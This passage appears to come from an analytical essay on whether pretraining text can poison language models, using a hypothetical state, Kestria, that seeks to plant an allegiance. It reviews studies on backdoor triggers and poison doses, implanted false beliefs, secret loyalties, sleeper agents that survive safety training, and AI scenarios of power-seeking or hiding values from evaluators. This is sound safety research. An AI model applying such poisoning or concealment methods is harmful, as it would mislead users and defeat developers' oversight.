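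The 0.001% dose was very small, but still about six times the share that 250 documents had in the largest run by Souly and colleagues. It would be about 1,500 documents of the same length in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, and nearly 90,000 in one of 15 trillion. The gibberish trigger made the poisoned models' output break down, whereas an increase of 4.8% is a modest change in how often a model gives bad answers. But this effect needs no trigger, so it can reach ordinary users who ask ordinary questions, the people Kestria wants to persuade.

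The surrounding text protects some medical topics better than others. In the supplement to their article, Alber and colleagues counted how often medical terms occurred in The Pile, a widely used public corpus. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and names of particular medicines were among the rarest. By the reasoning above, it should take fewer documents to implant a falsehood about an obscure drug than one about blood pressure. Likewise, a falsehood about an obscure border dispute should take fewer than one about a world war.

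To measure how the effect of such poison changes with the dose, Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company or product over another and tested how often the trained model preferred the favoured one. In their smallest base model, with 65 million parameters, poison at 0.1% of tokens raised that preference by 18.6 percentage points over a clean model. At 0.01% the rise was 9.5 points, and at 0.001% it was 3.0. These results don't prove that the share of poison matters more than the count, because in a model of a given size a lower rate also means fewer poisoned tokens. To separate the two, someone would have to hold the number of comments fixed while enlarging the corpus, as Souly and colleagues did with their trigger.

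General damage to a model also seems to follow the poison rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, fitted a power law:

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

C and a are constant for a given model at a given stage of training, but both changed as training went on. Larger models were more sensitive. The experiments used more poison than backdoor studies do and did not try to implant a hidden behaviour, so the law describes a generally contaminated corpus better than a targeted attack. The result does show that the number of documents does not always determine the effect of bad data.

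### Secrets that appear nowhere in the corpus

In all of these experiments, someone searching the corpus could have found the planted claim or behaviour. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can also learn a response that appears nowhere in its training data. The aim was to help dataset owners find out whether somebody had trained a model on their text. An owner would add text that teaches a model a secret response to a secret prompt, then later give the suspect model that prompt and see whether it produced the response.

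Their method relies on the fact that every training text pushes the weights in a particular direction, called its gradient. They calculated the direction in which the secret itself would push, then searched for other texts that pushed the same way. In their notation, they looked for a poison text that maximised

$$\cos\left(\nabla_\theta L^{(s)},\ \nabla_\theta L^{(p)}\right)$$

where the two terms are the gradients of the secret and of the poison. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers then trained new models, with between 135 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on corpora of 5 or 10 billion tokens that contained the poison but not the secret.

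Poison making up less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough to teach a model secret responses. The test checked whether the secret response appeared among the model's most likely next tokens. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model not trained on the poison would have any given secret token in its top 20 about 0.04% of the time. The probability of getting results at least as good as the largest model's across four secrets by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Larger models learned the secrets more easily, and in one test the method still worked when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens.

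A developer therefore can't rule out a planted behaviour by searching the corpus for it. But the practical danger looks smaller, at least for now. The poison texts were a jumble of words, and a standard quality classifier rated every one as low quality. Filters like those used for Dolma 3 would probably discard most of them. The attacker must also train a model to design the poison and know which tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, the target will use. Bouaziz and colleagues did not establish that their poison works with a different one. The secrets were also random strings, so, as with the gibberish trigger, no ordinary text counteracted them. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the same method could plant an opinion.

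### Can 250 documents corrupt any model?

Anthropic limits the 250-document result to simple, low-stakes backdoors and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Many readers have nevertheless taken the result as a general law. Two of the paper's co-authors, Davies and Gal (2025), wrote in a short notice under the same title that 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, lists as a key finding that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples, not on their share of the training data.

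The result may not hold for today's leading systems, which are far larger than the biggest model tested, at 13 billion parameters. Developers also now train many models well past the Chinchilla ratio. Models in the experiment received at most about 40 tokens of clean text per parameter, while a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would receive about 1,150. Such a model would see much more clean text between poisoned documents, and clean training did weaken the backdoor in Pythia. The researchers found no evidence that the number of poisoned documents must rise under those conditions, but they did not test them.

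The doubt about whether the result extends to other behaviours matters more for allegiances. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or drop its safety rules than to make it produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues say they explored only a narrow set of backdoors, and they ask whether more complex behaviour would take more data. A Kestrian slant would also differ from their backdoor in its trigger. It would have to show whenever a user mentioned Kestria, and the country's name already appears in thousands of clean documents where nothing strange follows it.

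The experiment also started with the poison already in the corpus and mostly ended before any post-training. Anthropic argues that getting the poison into the corpus is the attacker's main difficulty. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one particular page could make that page longer, so knowing that 250 documents are enough does not help much without a way to get them in.

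A year later, researchers have tested only part of this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the warning that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could plant a complex policy for stealing data in a frontier model, but adds no experiment. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a harmful action in models that operate a computer, mostly at a poison rate of 0.1%. When they cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, a model with 4 billion parameters took the action at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts. They trained only one model with that number, but the result suggests that 250 documents are probably too few for that behaviour in a model of that size. Because they trained no model above 4 billion parameters and always used a corpus of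 100 billion tokens, we still don't know whether a complex behaviour needs a fixed number of documents larger than 250 or a fixed share of the training data.

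## Can pretraining text give a model a belief, a preference or a goal?

To plant a backdoor, an attacker usually trains the model on examples of the behaviour, such as gibberish after a trigger. Kestria's articles would contain few examples of anything an assistant does. They would instead claim that Dolmark started the war, that Kestria deserves the world's support, and perhaps that trustworthy AI models take Kestria's side. Such text can change an assistant only if the claims affect the model's behaviour in situations they never described.

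### From description to behaviour

In what researchers call out-of-context learning, a model absorbs a statement during training and later applies it in a different setting, where the statement isn't in the prompt. Suppose a corpus contains many articles saying that an AI assistant called Larkspur answers in French. To predict these articles well, the model has to connect the name with French. The same weights generate all of the model's text, so if it later has to write one of Larkspur's replies, French words may become more likely, even though no article quoted a reply.

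At this stage Larkspur is only one of many characters the model can write about. Post-training teaches the model to write the replies of a single character, the assistant, and usually gives that character a name and a maker. If a developer names its assistant Larkspur, the articles become a description of the model itself. Even without a matching name, the web contains plenty of text about AI assistants in general, which may shape any model that learns it is an AI assistant.

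A simplified formula separates the two steps:

$$p(\text{action}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{c} p(c\mid\text{prompt})\; p(\text{action}\mid c,\text{prompt})$$

Here c is a character that the model might be writing as. Text about a character changes the last term (how that character acts), while post-training largely changes the term before it (which character the model writes as). Nobody has established that models compute anything like this sum, but it shows why a corpus full of text about AI models devoted to Kestria might have no effect, since the model could learn about those characters and still write its assistant as a different one.

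There is some direct evidence that descriptions can affect how a model behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that only discussed whether Claude cheats on its training tasks could make a model cheat more or less.

### False beliefs

Researchers have tested implanting false beliefs through text more thoroughly than implanting anything else. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 realistic documents that assumed a false claim was true, then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them as if they were additional pretraining text. Haiku was already a finished assistant, so no safety training followed.

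They counted a model as believing a claim if it behaved consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. Their tests included quizzes and open questions. In the hardest test, the model read detailed descriptions of the true and the false version and had to reason about which was more likely.

The false claims ranged from the believable (twelve nations were bidding to host the 2034 World Cup) to the absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square). The trained models accepted all but the most absurd, and scores on the hardest test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. Sometimes a model showed a belief only in certain contexts. For example, Haiku used the cube law to solve a physics problem but identified it as false when shown both versions side by side.

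One critic compared such models to Soviet party members, who learned to repeat what the newspapers printed whether or not they believed it. A co-author replied that the training text looked like ordinary web pages, so nobody had taught the assistant to recite anything, yet it made the false claims in conversation.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) devised tests that bear on this dispute. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's assistant Llama 3.3 70B. They compared training on synthetic documents with using a persuasive system prompt and with editing the weights directly.

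The researchers first tested whether a claim would spread to related tasks. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F (350°F is standard), they had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on documents generally used the false claims in such tasks, although less reliably when the claims were absurd. The system prompt also worked well, but direct editing did not.

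The prompt's effect often disappeared when someone challenged the claim. Models trained on documents mostly kept to their claims, even after the researchers told them that their recent training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They often argued back with supporting details during four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference.

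Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity using probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from this activity whether a model represents a statement as true. Ordinary probes usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The researchers then trained stricter probes specifically to detect implanted falsehoods, and tested each one on a topic left out of its training. The stricter probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed every false claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five plausible false claims about earlier events.

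The model may have believed a claim even when a probe flagged it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes detected this difference.

A false account of who fired the first shot in the border war is a plausible claim about an earlier event, so it might come to look like real knowledge. But in Slocum and colleagues' training runs, half of the documents supported the false claim. In a pretraining corpus, 40,000 articles blaming Dolmark would be a tiny fraction of the text and would have to compete with everything else on the war. The experiments show how firmly a model can hold an implanted belief, but not how much text an outsider would need to implant one.

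Later experiments support the main finding, though implanted facts didn't always affect other beliefs as expected. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents to believe one false fact. They resisted push-back better than models trained to adopt whatever facts their prompt listed. *What happens when you train models on false facts* examines how implanted facts affected other beliefs. In a model with 3 billion parameters, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but so did unrelated ones that should not have changed. In an 8-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs changed less, but related ones didn't always update.

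### Preferences and values

A model could blame Dolmark for the war and still judge Kestrian and Dolmarkian suppliers on their merits. Slocum and colleagues implanted only isolated factual claims and say they did not test beliefs about what is good or right.

Other experiments have changed models' preferences. Graf and colleagues planted comments that made small base models favour one brand over another. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' political tilt weakened as questions moved further from the training material, but still affected a separate task measuring gender bias. These conversations demonstrated opinions, though, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what training on articles could do.

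In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used descriptions instead. After pretraining and before alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a Model Spec, a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and end up with different values, depending on which spec their documents had discussed.

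The same good answers can therefore teach different values to models previously trained on different documents. A developer who checked only the post-training examples might find nothing that favours Kestria and still not know what values the model would learn from them. But Li and colleagues had advantages that an outside propagandist lacks. They chose every document in this extra stage and ran it immediately before the training whose effect they wanted to steer.

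### Text about how AI models behave

Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closer to the situation on the open web in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models from scratch. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model received ordinary web text, and another received web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI models facing high-stakes decisions. In one model's documents the AI behaved badly, and in the other's it behaved well.

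The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with a choice between two actions. The bad action always offered the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the model had to design its successor, and could either make it faithful to the developer's specification or make it loyal to the model's own values while hiding this from evaluators.

The synthetic documents depicted situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether the effect would spread to them. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each base model, told that it was an AI assistant, chose the bad action.

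| Text about AI in the corpus | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions of good behaviour had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while descriptions of bad behaviour had a small effect that did not. Ordinary web text may already contain so many descriptions of rogue AIs that a few million more documents about them have little effect on a model, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

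All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. When the system prompt instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad AI also ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a behaviour more easily when the model's earlier training data contained many examples of it.

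Kestria therefore can't assume that a description will push an assistant towards what it depicts. The timing of the text also mattered. When the researchers added the synthetic documents only at the end of base training, a tenth as much text changed the base models more than spreading the documents throughout, and some of the increases in bad behaviour persisted after post-training. With documents depicting good behaviour, the finished model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time if the documents came only at the very end and 13.2% if they were present throughout. An outsider who publishes web pages can't control when in training they are used.

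Each synthetic dataset contained about 7.5 million documents, roughly 30,000 times the 250 that were enough to implant a gibberish backdoor. Models that read the synthetic documents only at the end of base training needed about a tenth as many, still roughly 3,000 times the backdoor figure. Tice and colleagues leave open whether larger models would need more documents.

The study has other limits. The models picked from two written options and never had to carry out a plan. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, so they don't know how much the results vary by chance. The safety examples in their post-training mostly concerned dangerous information and toxic language rather than the behaviours tested, so a developer who trained directly against power-seeking might have removed more of the difference. The documents also described how AIs in general behave and did not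 give them a country or company to serve.

### Bringing out a character

Sometimes a little training is enough to bring out a character that the model already knows well. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an example, which they call weird generalization. They fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as his dog's name, without naming him. The model began to answer as Hitler on other subjects too. The researchers could also make the character appear only when a prompt included a particular formatting instruction.

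Fine-tuning on a small dataset of example answers changed which character the model wrote as, and the model then answered questions that the dataset did not cover. Everything else it knew about Hitler came from pretraining. Because the change came from fine-tuning on example answers, the experiment does not show that web pages can make a model adopt a character.

How far fine-tuning spreads beyond its subject may be fairly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained a persona in one domain and measured how often it appeared there and elsewhere. If r_in and r_out are those two rates, the results roughly followed a line:

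$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{out}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{in}})$$

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and a and b set the height and slope of the line. Qwen and Llama models fell on much the same line. Shorter training reduced the spread, mainly because it also weakened the persona in its own domain. For unsafe behaviour, however, training only the later layers reduced the spread but left the behaviour strong where the researchers had trained it.

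If an allegiance followed a similar rule, a model that learned to favour Kestria strongly on border questions would also favour it on other questions. This might help Kestria, or it might expose the tampering. This is speculation, because Mukherjee and colleagues did not study allegiances.

How far a behaviour spreads beyond a character also depends on how closely that character resembles the model's usual one. In the 2026 experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, cheating that a model learned while playing a competitor mostly stayed in that role. When the researchers first trained the model to write in the role much as it writes by default, their measure of how far the cheating was confined to the role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. A Kestrian spy in a novel is very different from the default assistant, which may be why models can train on thousands of spy novels without starting to act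 like spies.

### Is a loyalty just a larger backdoor?

Kwon, who argued that a loyalty is harder to implant than a backdoor, thinks the existing experiments leave a large gap. A model that names Kestria as its favourite country, or plays a Kestrian official on request, has not shown that it will pursue Kestria's interests when nobody mentions them. A model trained to give unusually generous help to users who say they work for Kestria might learn only to be generous to those users. It would then have no reason to add a flaw when writing software for Dolmark's army.

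The commenter who disagreed with Kwon saw the Hitler result as evidence for the opposite view. The model inferred from a few details that it was supposed to be Hitler, then used other information about him to answer new questions. The commenter argued that an assistant with a hidden sympathy for some government is no more complicated a character than Hitler, so a model could learn a loyalty much as it learns a conditional change of persona.

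Kwon accepts part of this, agreeing that pretraining text might establish a detailed character with a hidden loyalty and that later fine-tuning might bring that character out. Kwon also concedes that the line between a goal and a fixed response is blurry, since a model could learn to write down a goal as a fixed response and then act on what it had written. Banerjee and Aarne likewise accept that an attacker might use the same techniques to plant either a crude backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty. They distinguish the two by whether the model can scheme on the attacker's behalf.

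The Hitler experiment weakens the claim that a model needs an example of everything it will do. But a model answering as Hitler only has to answer the question it is given, and it doesn't hide the persona. A secretly loyal model would also have to conceal its loyalty and decide when to act on it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first research models with a narrow secret loyalty, which came from fine-tuning. None of these experiments produced a loyalty to a particular principal from pretraining text alone.

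If pretraining supplies a character and later training brings it out, it also matters who does the later training. Li and colleagues controlled both steps, as a developer or a well-placed insider could, but Kestria's press office controls neither. It can publish stories about an assistant that secretly serves Kestria, but the developer's post-training determines which character the assistant takes on, and the developer is trying to bring out a different one. The stories would have to change what the model predicts about AI assistants in general, or about that developer's assistant by name. Tice and colleagues showed that text can change what a model predicts about assistants in general when the trait is general good behaviour, but they placed hundreds of thousands of documents or more in the corpus themselves.

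## Does a planted behaviour survive later fine-tuning and safety training?

Suppose Kestria's articles have affected a base model. Post-training adjusts the same weights that hold whatever Kestria planted, so it might remove the planted behaviour without the developer ever knowing it was there. In experiments so far, some behaviours have survived almost intact and others have nearly vanished. The results also conflict on whether larger models are safer.

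### Backdoors added after pretraining

Much of the worry about persistent backdoors comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then tried to remove them. Some models wrote insecure code when a trigger was present. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which finds inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

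Hubinger and colleagues added these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Someone who can only publish web pages cannot do that. The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that a backdoor planted through web pages would be strong enough to survive it.

### Four aims, one poison rate

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to plant poison during pretraining and follow its effects through post-training. The researchers trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the original OLMo models' corpus, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. The poisoned documents contained examples of the behaviour they wanted to implant. Each model then went through SFT on examples of helpful and safe answers, followed by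 DPO. The researchers pursued four aims and trained a separate set of models for each.

The most successful poison made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as gibberish if another language model gave it a perplexity above 100. After SFT and DPO, the trigger still produced gibberish in up to 100% of replies. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones. This was the only attack the researchers also tested at lower doses. Poisoning 0.01% of tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and the effect was still clear at 0.001%.

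A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions that a company had placed there. The researchers measured how much of the prompt reappeared in the worst of ten replies. Compared with a known method of extracting prompts from clean models, the backdoor leaked slightly less in the smallest model and more in the larger ones, so it too had survived post-training.

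The attack that failed was meant to make models comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. After safety training, a classifier did not consistently rate the poisoned models' replies as less safe than those of clean models, but the trigger often made the poisoned models incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complex pattern. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of the same size. Another possible reason is that safety training directly discouraged complying with harmful requests, whereas none of the post-training data discouraged writing gibberish after a strange string.

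The remaining aim needed no trigger and is the closest to what Kestria wants. The researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer. The poison always favoured one of the products, chosen at random, or the wrong answer to the factual question. They wrote 50 questions for each comparison, used 40 in the poison and kept 10 for testing. The attack counted as successful if the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the poisoned choice than to one favouring the alternative. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models were consistently biased towards the poisoned choice for both products and facts. The test compared two prepared sentences, so it didn't measure how often a user would have received the biased answer.

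Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data. If someone could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia just before a snapshot, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data, the edits could amount to 0.27% of the corpus. This estimate depends heavily on the corpus, and in the Dolma 3 pool the same edits would affect only about 0.004% of the documents.

Of the four aims, only prompt repetition clearly got stronger as models got larger. The other three showed no pattern that size would explain.

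### A preference that faded

In 2026, two teams trained models of several sizes and reported clearer trends, but in opposite directions. Graf and colleagues wanted to find out whether the comments they had traced through the filters would affect a finished model, so they planted preferences like those Zhang and colleagues had used. They used three pairs of rivals (carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and vaccine makers), each in a separate set of models. For each pair, they wrote 60 short comparisons by hand, all favouring the same company for different reasons. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing.

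The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens of text per parameter. They then went through supervised fine-tuning on chat and safety examples that contained no poison. The table gives the results for a poison rate of 0.1%. Each shift is how often the poisoned model preferred the favoured company minus how often a clean model of the same size did, in percentage points.

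| Parameters | Shift in the base model | Shift after SFT | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The base models shifted by about the same amount at every size, but the larger ones lost more of the shift during supervised fine-tuning. A developer would find this encouraging, since the models people use are far larger than the ones tested.

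The shifts that remain after SFT are small enough to treat with caution. Graf and colleagues report no error bars and used only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. In the largest model, poison rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% left shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points. A hundredfold increase in poison made no clear difference, so some of the remaining shift may be chance. At the lowest rate, the base models' shift grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, but after SFT the shifts ranged from 1.5 to 4.2 points with no trend by model size.

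Part of the fall may come from a change in test format rather than from forgetting. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same style as its poisoned data, but tested the finished models in a chat format. A preference that the model had learned to express in comments might be less visible in a conversation even if SFT had not weakened it.

The style of the comments also mattered. When the researchers wrote them in the plainest prose, the hardest style for a filter to detect, the base models shifted almost as much as before, but after SFT the largest model's shift was close to zero (−0.3 points). Kestria's articles would resemble these plain comments more than the other versions.

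### An action that survived

Hu and colleagues planted a harmful action in models that operate a computer by typing commands. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, at a poison rate of 0.1%, and repeated each training run three times. Their clean post-training consisted of SFT on about 144,000 examples of conversation, reasoning, safe answers and computer use, then DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 computer tasks with checkable results. This was light compared with the post-training by Tice and colleagues, who used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs.

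They tested two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that users might naturally include in their requests, so nobody would have to plant it once the model was in use. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place somewhere the model would read it.

Most of the paper's results use a measure called Pass@32. The researchers gave the model each test prompt 32 times and counted the prompt as a success for the attacker if the harmful command appeared at least once. Hu and colleagues justify this by pointing out that an attacker may get many chances and need only one. But it makes a rare behaviour look common. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then

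$$\text{Pass@32} = 1-(1-p)^{32}$$

and a p of only 2% gives a Pass@32 of 48%. The table therefore includes the success rate for a single try. All figures are averages over three runs after the whole of post-training, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
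| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

On average, success rose with model size for both triggers and by both measures, but the runs varied widely. With the ordinary trigger, the best 0.6-billion-parameter model did better than the worst 1.7-billion-parameter model.

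With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter models succeeded on 1.8% of single tries. Pass@32 was 10.5%, but it would have been about 44% if every prompt had been equally likely to succeed. A few prompts must therefore have set off the action often, while most never did. An allegiance is supposed to show across many situations, so the single-try figures are the better guide to whether text could plant one.

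Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the test requests and not the triggers, because the two triggers were tested on different kinds of requests. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set something up on a computer, where the harmful command could pass for a normal step. The rare string appeared in requests for unrelated chores, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing software. To run the harmful command in response to these, the model had to depart much further from what the user wanted.

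The poison did not noticeably harm the models in other ways. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned base models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. Clean models never produced the harmful command, and after post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of replies to requests without the trigger. A developer who tested only ability, or only ordinary requests, would have had almost no chance of noticing the poison.

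The way the documents presented the behaviour affected whether it survived. Hu and colleagues compared documents that acted it out, as in the 2024 experiment, with documents that only stated the rule while discussing something else. The table gives the results for the stated rule. When the documents acted the behaviour out, the 4-billion-parameter models reached only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one, even with 32 tries. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but leaves intact a belief about what a situation calls for. If so, the models were applying a description from pretraining to their own behaviour, as in the Larkspur example.

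### How much poison the action took

Hu and colleagues count 50,000 documents as 0.01% of their corpus, so the 0.1% in the main experiment was about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. Graf and colleagues estimated an inclusion rate of 0.13% for planted comments. At that rate, an attacker would have to try to plant comments on about 385 million web pages to get 500,000 documents into a corpus.

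For the rare string, the researchers also trained 4-billion-parameter models on less poison, with one run at each dose. Pass@32 was 20.0% with 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher score with 2,500 documents than with 50,000 to chance, presumably correctly. The two lower scores amount to 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, and to 0.04% and 0.07% of single tries. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor probably remained.

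The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues produced gibberish in every model they trained using 250 longer documents, which contained 420,000 tokens. A similar amount of text therefore achieved much less when the aim was to make a finished agent take a specific action. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five single runs, covering all three sizes, and the harmful command never appeared after post-training.

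### Which stage of post-training matters?

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor appeared more often after clean SFT. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 30.2% on Pass@32 as base models and 92.0% after SFT, because SFT taught them the format in which the researchers tested them. The average then changed little, at 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

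SFT had the opposite effect on a backdoor that another team had added to finished models. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer unknowingly builds a coding agent on someone else's tampered model. They fine-tuned a backdoor into three coding models until the trigger set off a harmful action every time. Then they trained the models on clean coding tasks, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, and measured success on a single try.

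| Parameters | Before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect on what was left. More SFT on the same data weakened the backdoor further in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it. The results did not rise or fall steadily with model size across a tenfold range of parameter counts. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so a one-point change represents a single prompt.

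Hubinger and colleagues also found that their backdoors stayed active after reinforcement learning. In one setup, the model inserted security flaws slightly more often after this training. According to Zhan and colleagues, Hubinger's team considered both chance and the model's improved skill as possible explanations.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than training it to imitate examples. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that a model forgets less when it learns from its own attempts, and links forgetting to how far an update shifts the model's output. Also, a model that never sees the trigger during reinforcement learning never attempts the harmful action, so it is never penalised for it. Reinforcement learning would work directly against the backdoor only if the developer included the trigger by accident.

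### Why might scale help one and hurt the other?

Larger models seem to retain less of a planted preference but more of a planted action. These two trends might not conflict, because they might apply to different sizes of model. The experiments hardly overlap in size, since Graf and colleagues stopped at 1.3 billion parameters and Hu and colleagues started at 0.6 billion. In the range that both covered, the preference that remained after SFT rose slightly, from 0.9 to 2.6 points.

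If they do conflict, clean data may be the reason. A small training step on a clean example changes the loss on the planted behaviour by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{planted}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{planted}}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}$$

where η is the learning rate and the other two terms are the gradients of the two losses. If the clean example pulls the weights against the planted behaviour, the product of the gradients is negative, the loss goes up and the behaviour weakens. If the two have nothing to do with each other, the product is close to zero and the behaviour stays as it was.

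A fine-tuning conversation that compares two carmakers fairly works against a planted preference for one of them. Examples about other subjects may too, because they teach the assistant to weigh both sides. A larger model might apply this lesson more widely, in which case scale would help remove the preference. Clean examples don't show the assistant how to respond to a rare trigger, so they should have little effect on a behaviour that depends on one. Hu and colleagues guess that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training.

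If this account is right, clean data should have interfered least with the rare string, but the rare string worked much worse than the ordinary text. The two triggers were tested on different requests, which might explain the discrepancy. Until someone tests both on the same requests, the results only weakly support the account.

The poison in the two studies also differed in variety. Graf and colleagues had 40 comparisons for each pair of companies, so they must have repeated them to fill 0.1% of the corpus. If each comparison was about 50 tokens long, it would have appeared about 1,300 times in the smallest model's corpus and 26,000 times in the largest one's. Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of different documents that stated the same rule. A model can predict a repeated passage by memorising its wording, but it can predict many different documents most easily by learning what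 they have in common. If larger models memorise more readily, a preference learned from repeated comparisons might be shallower in them.

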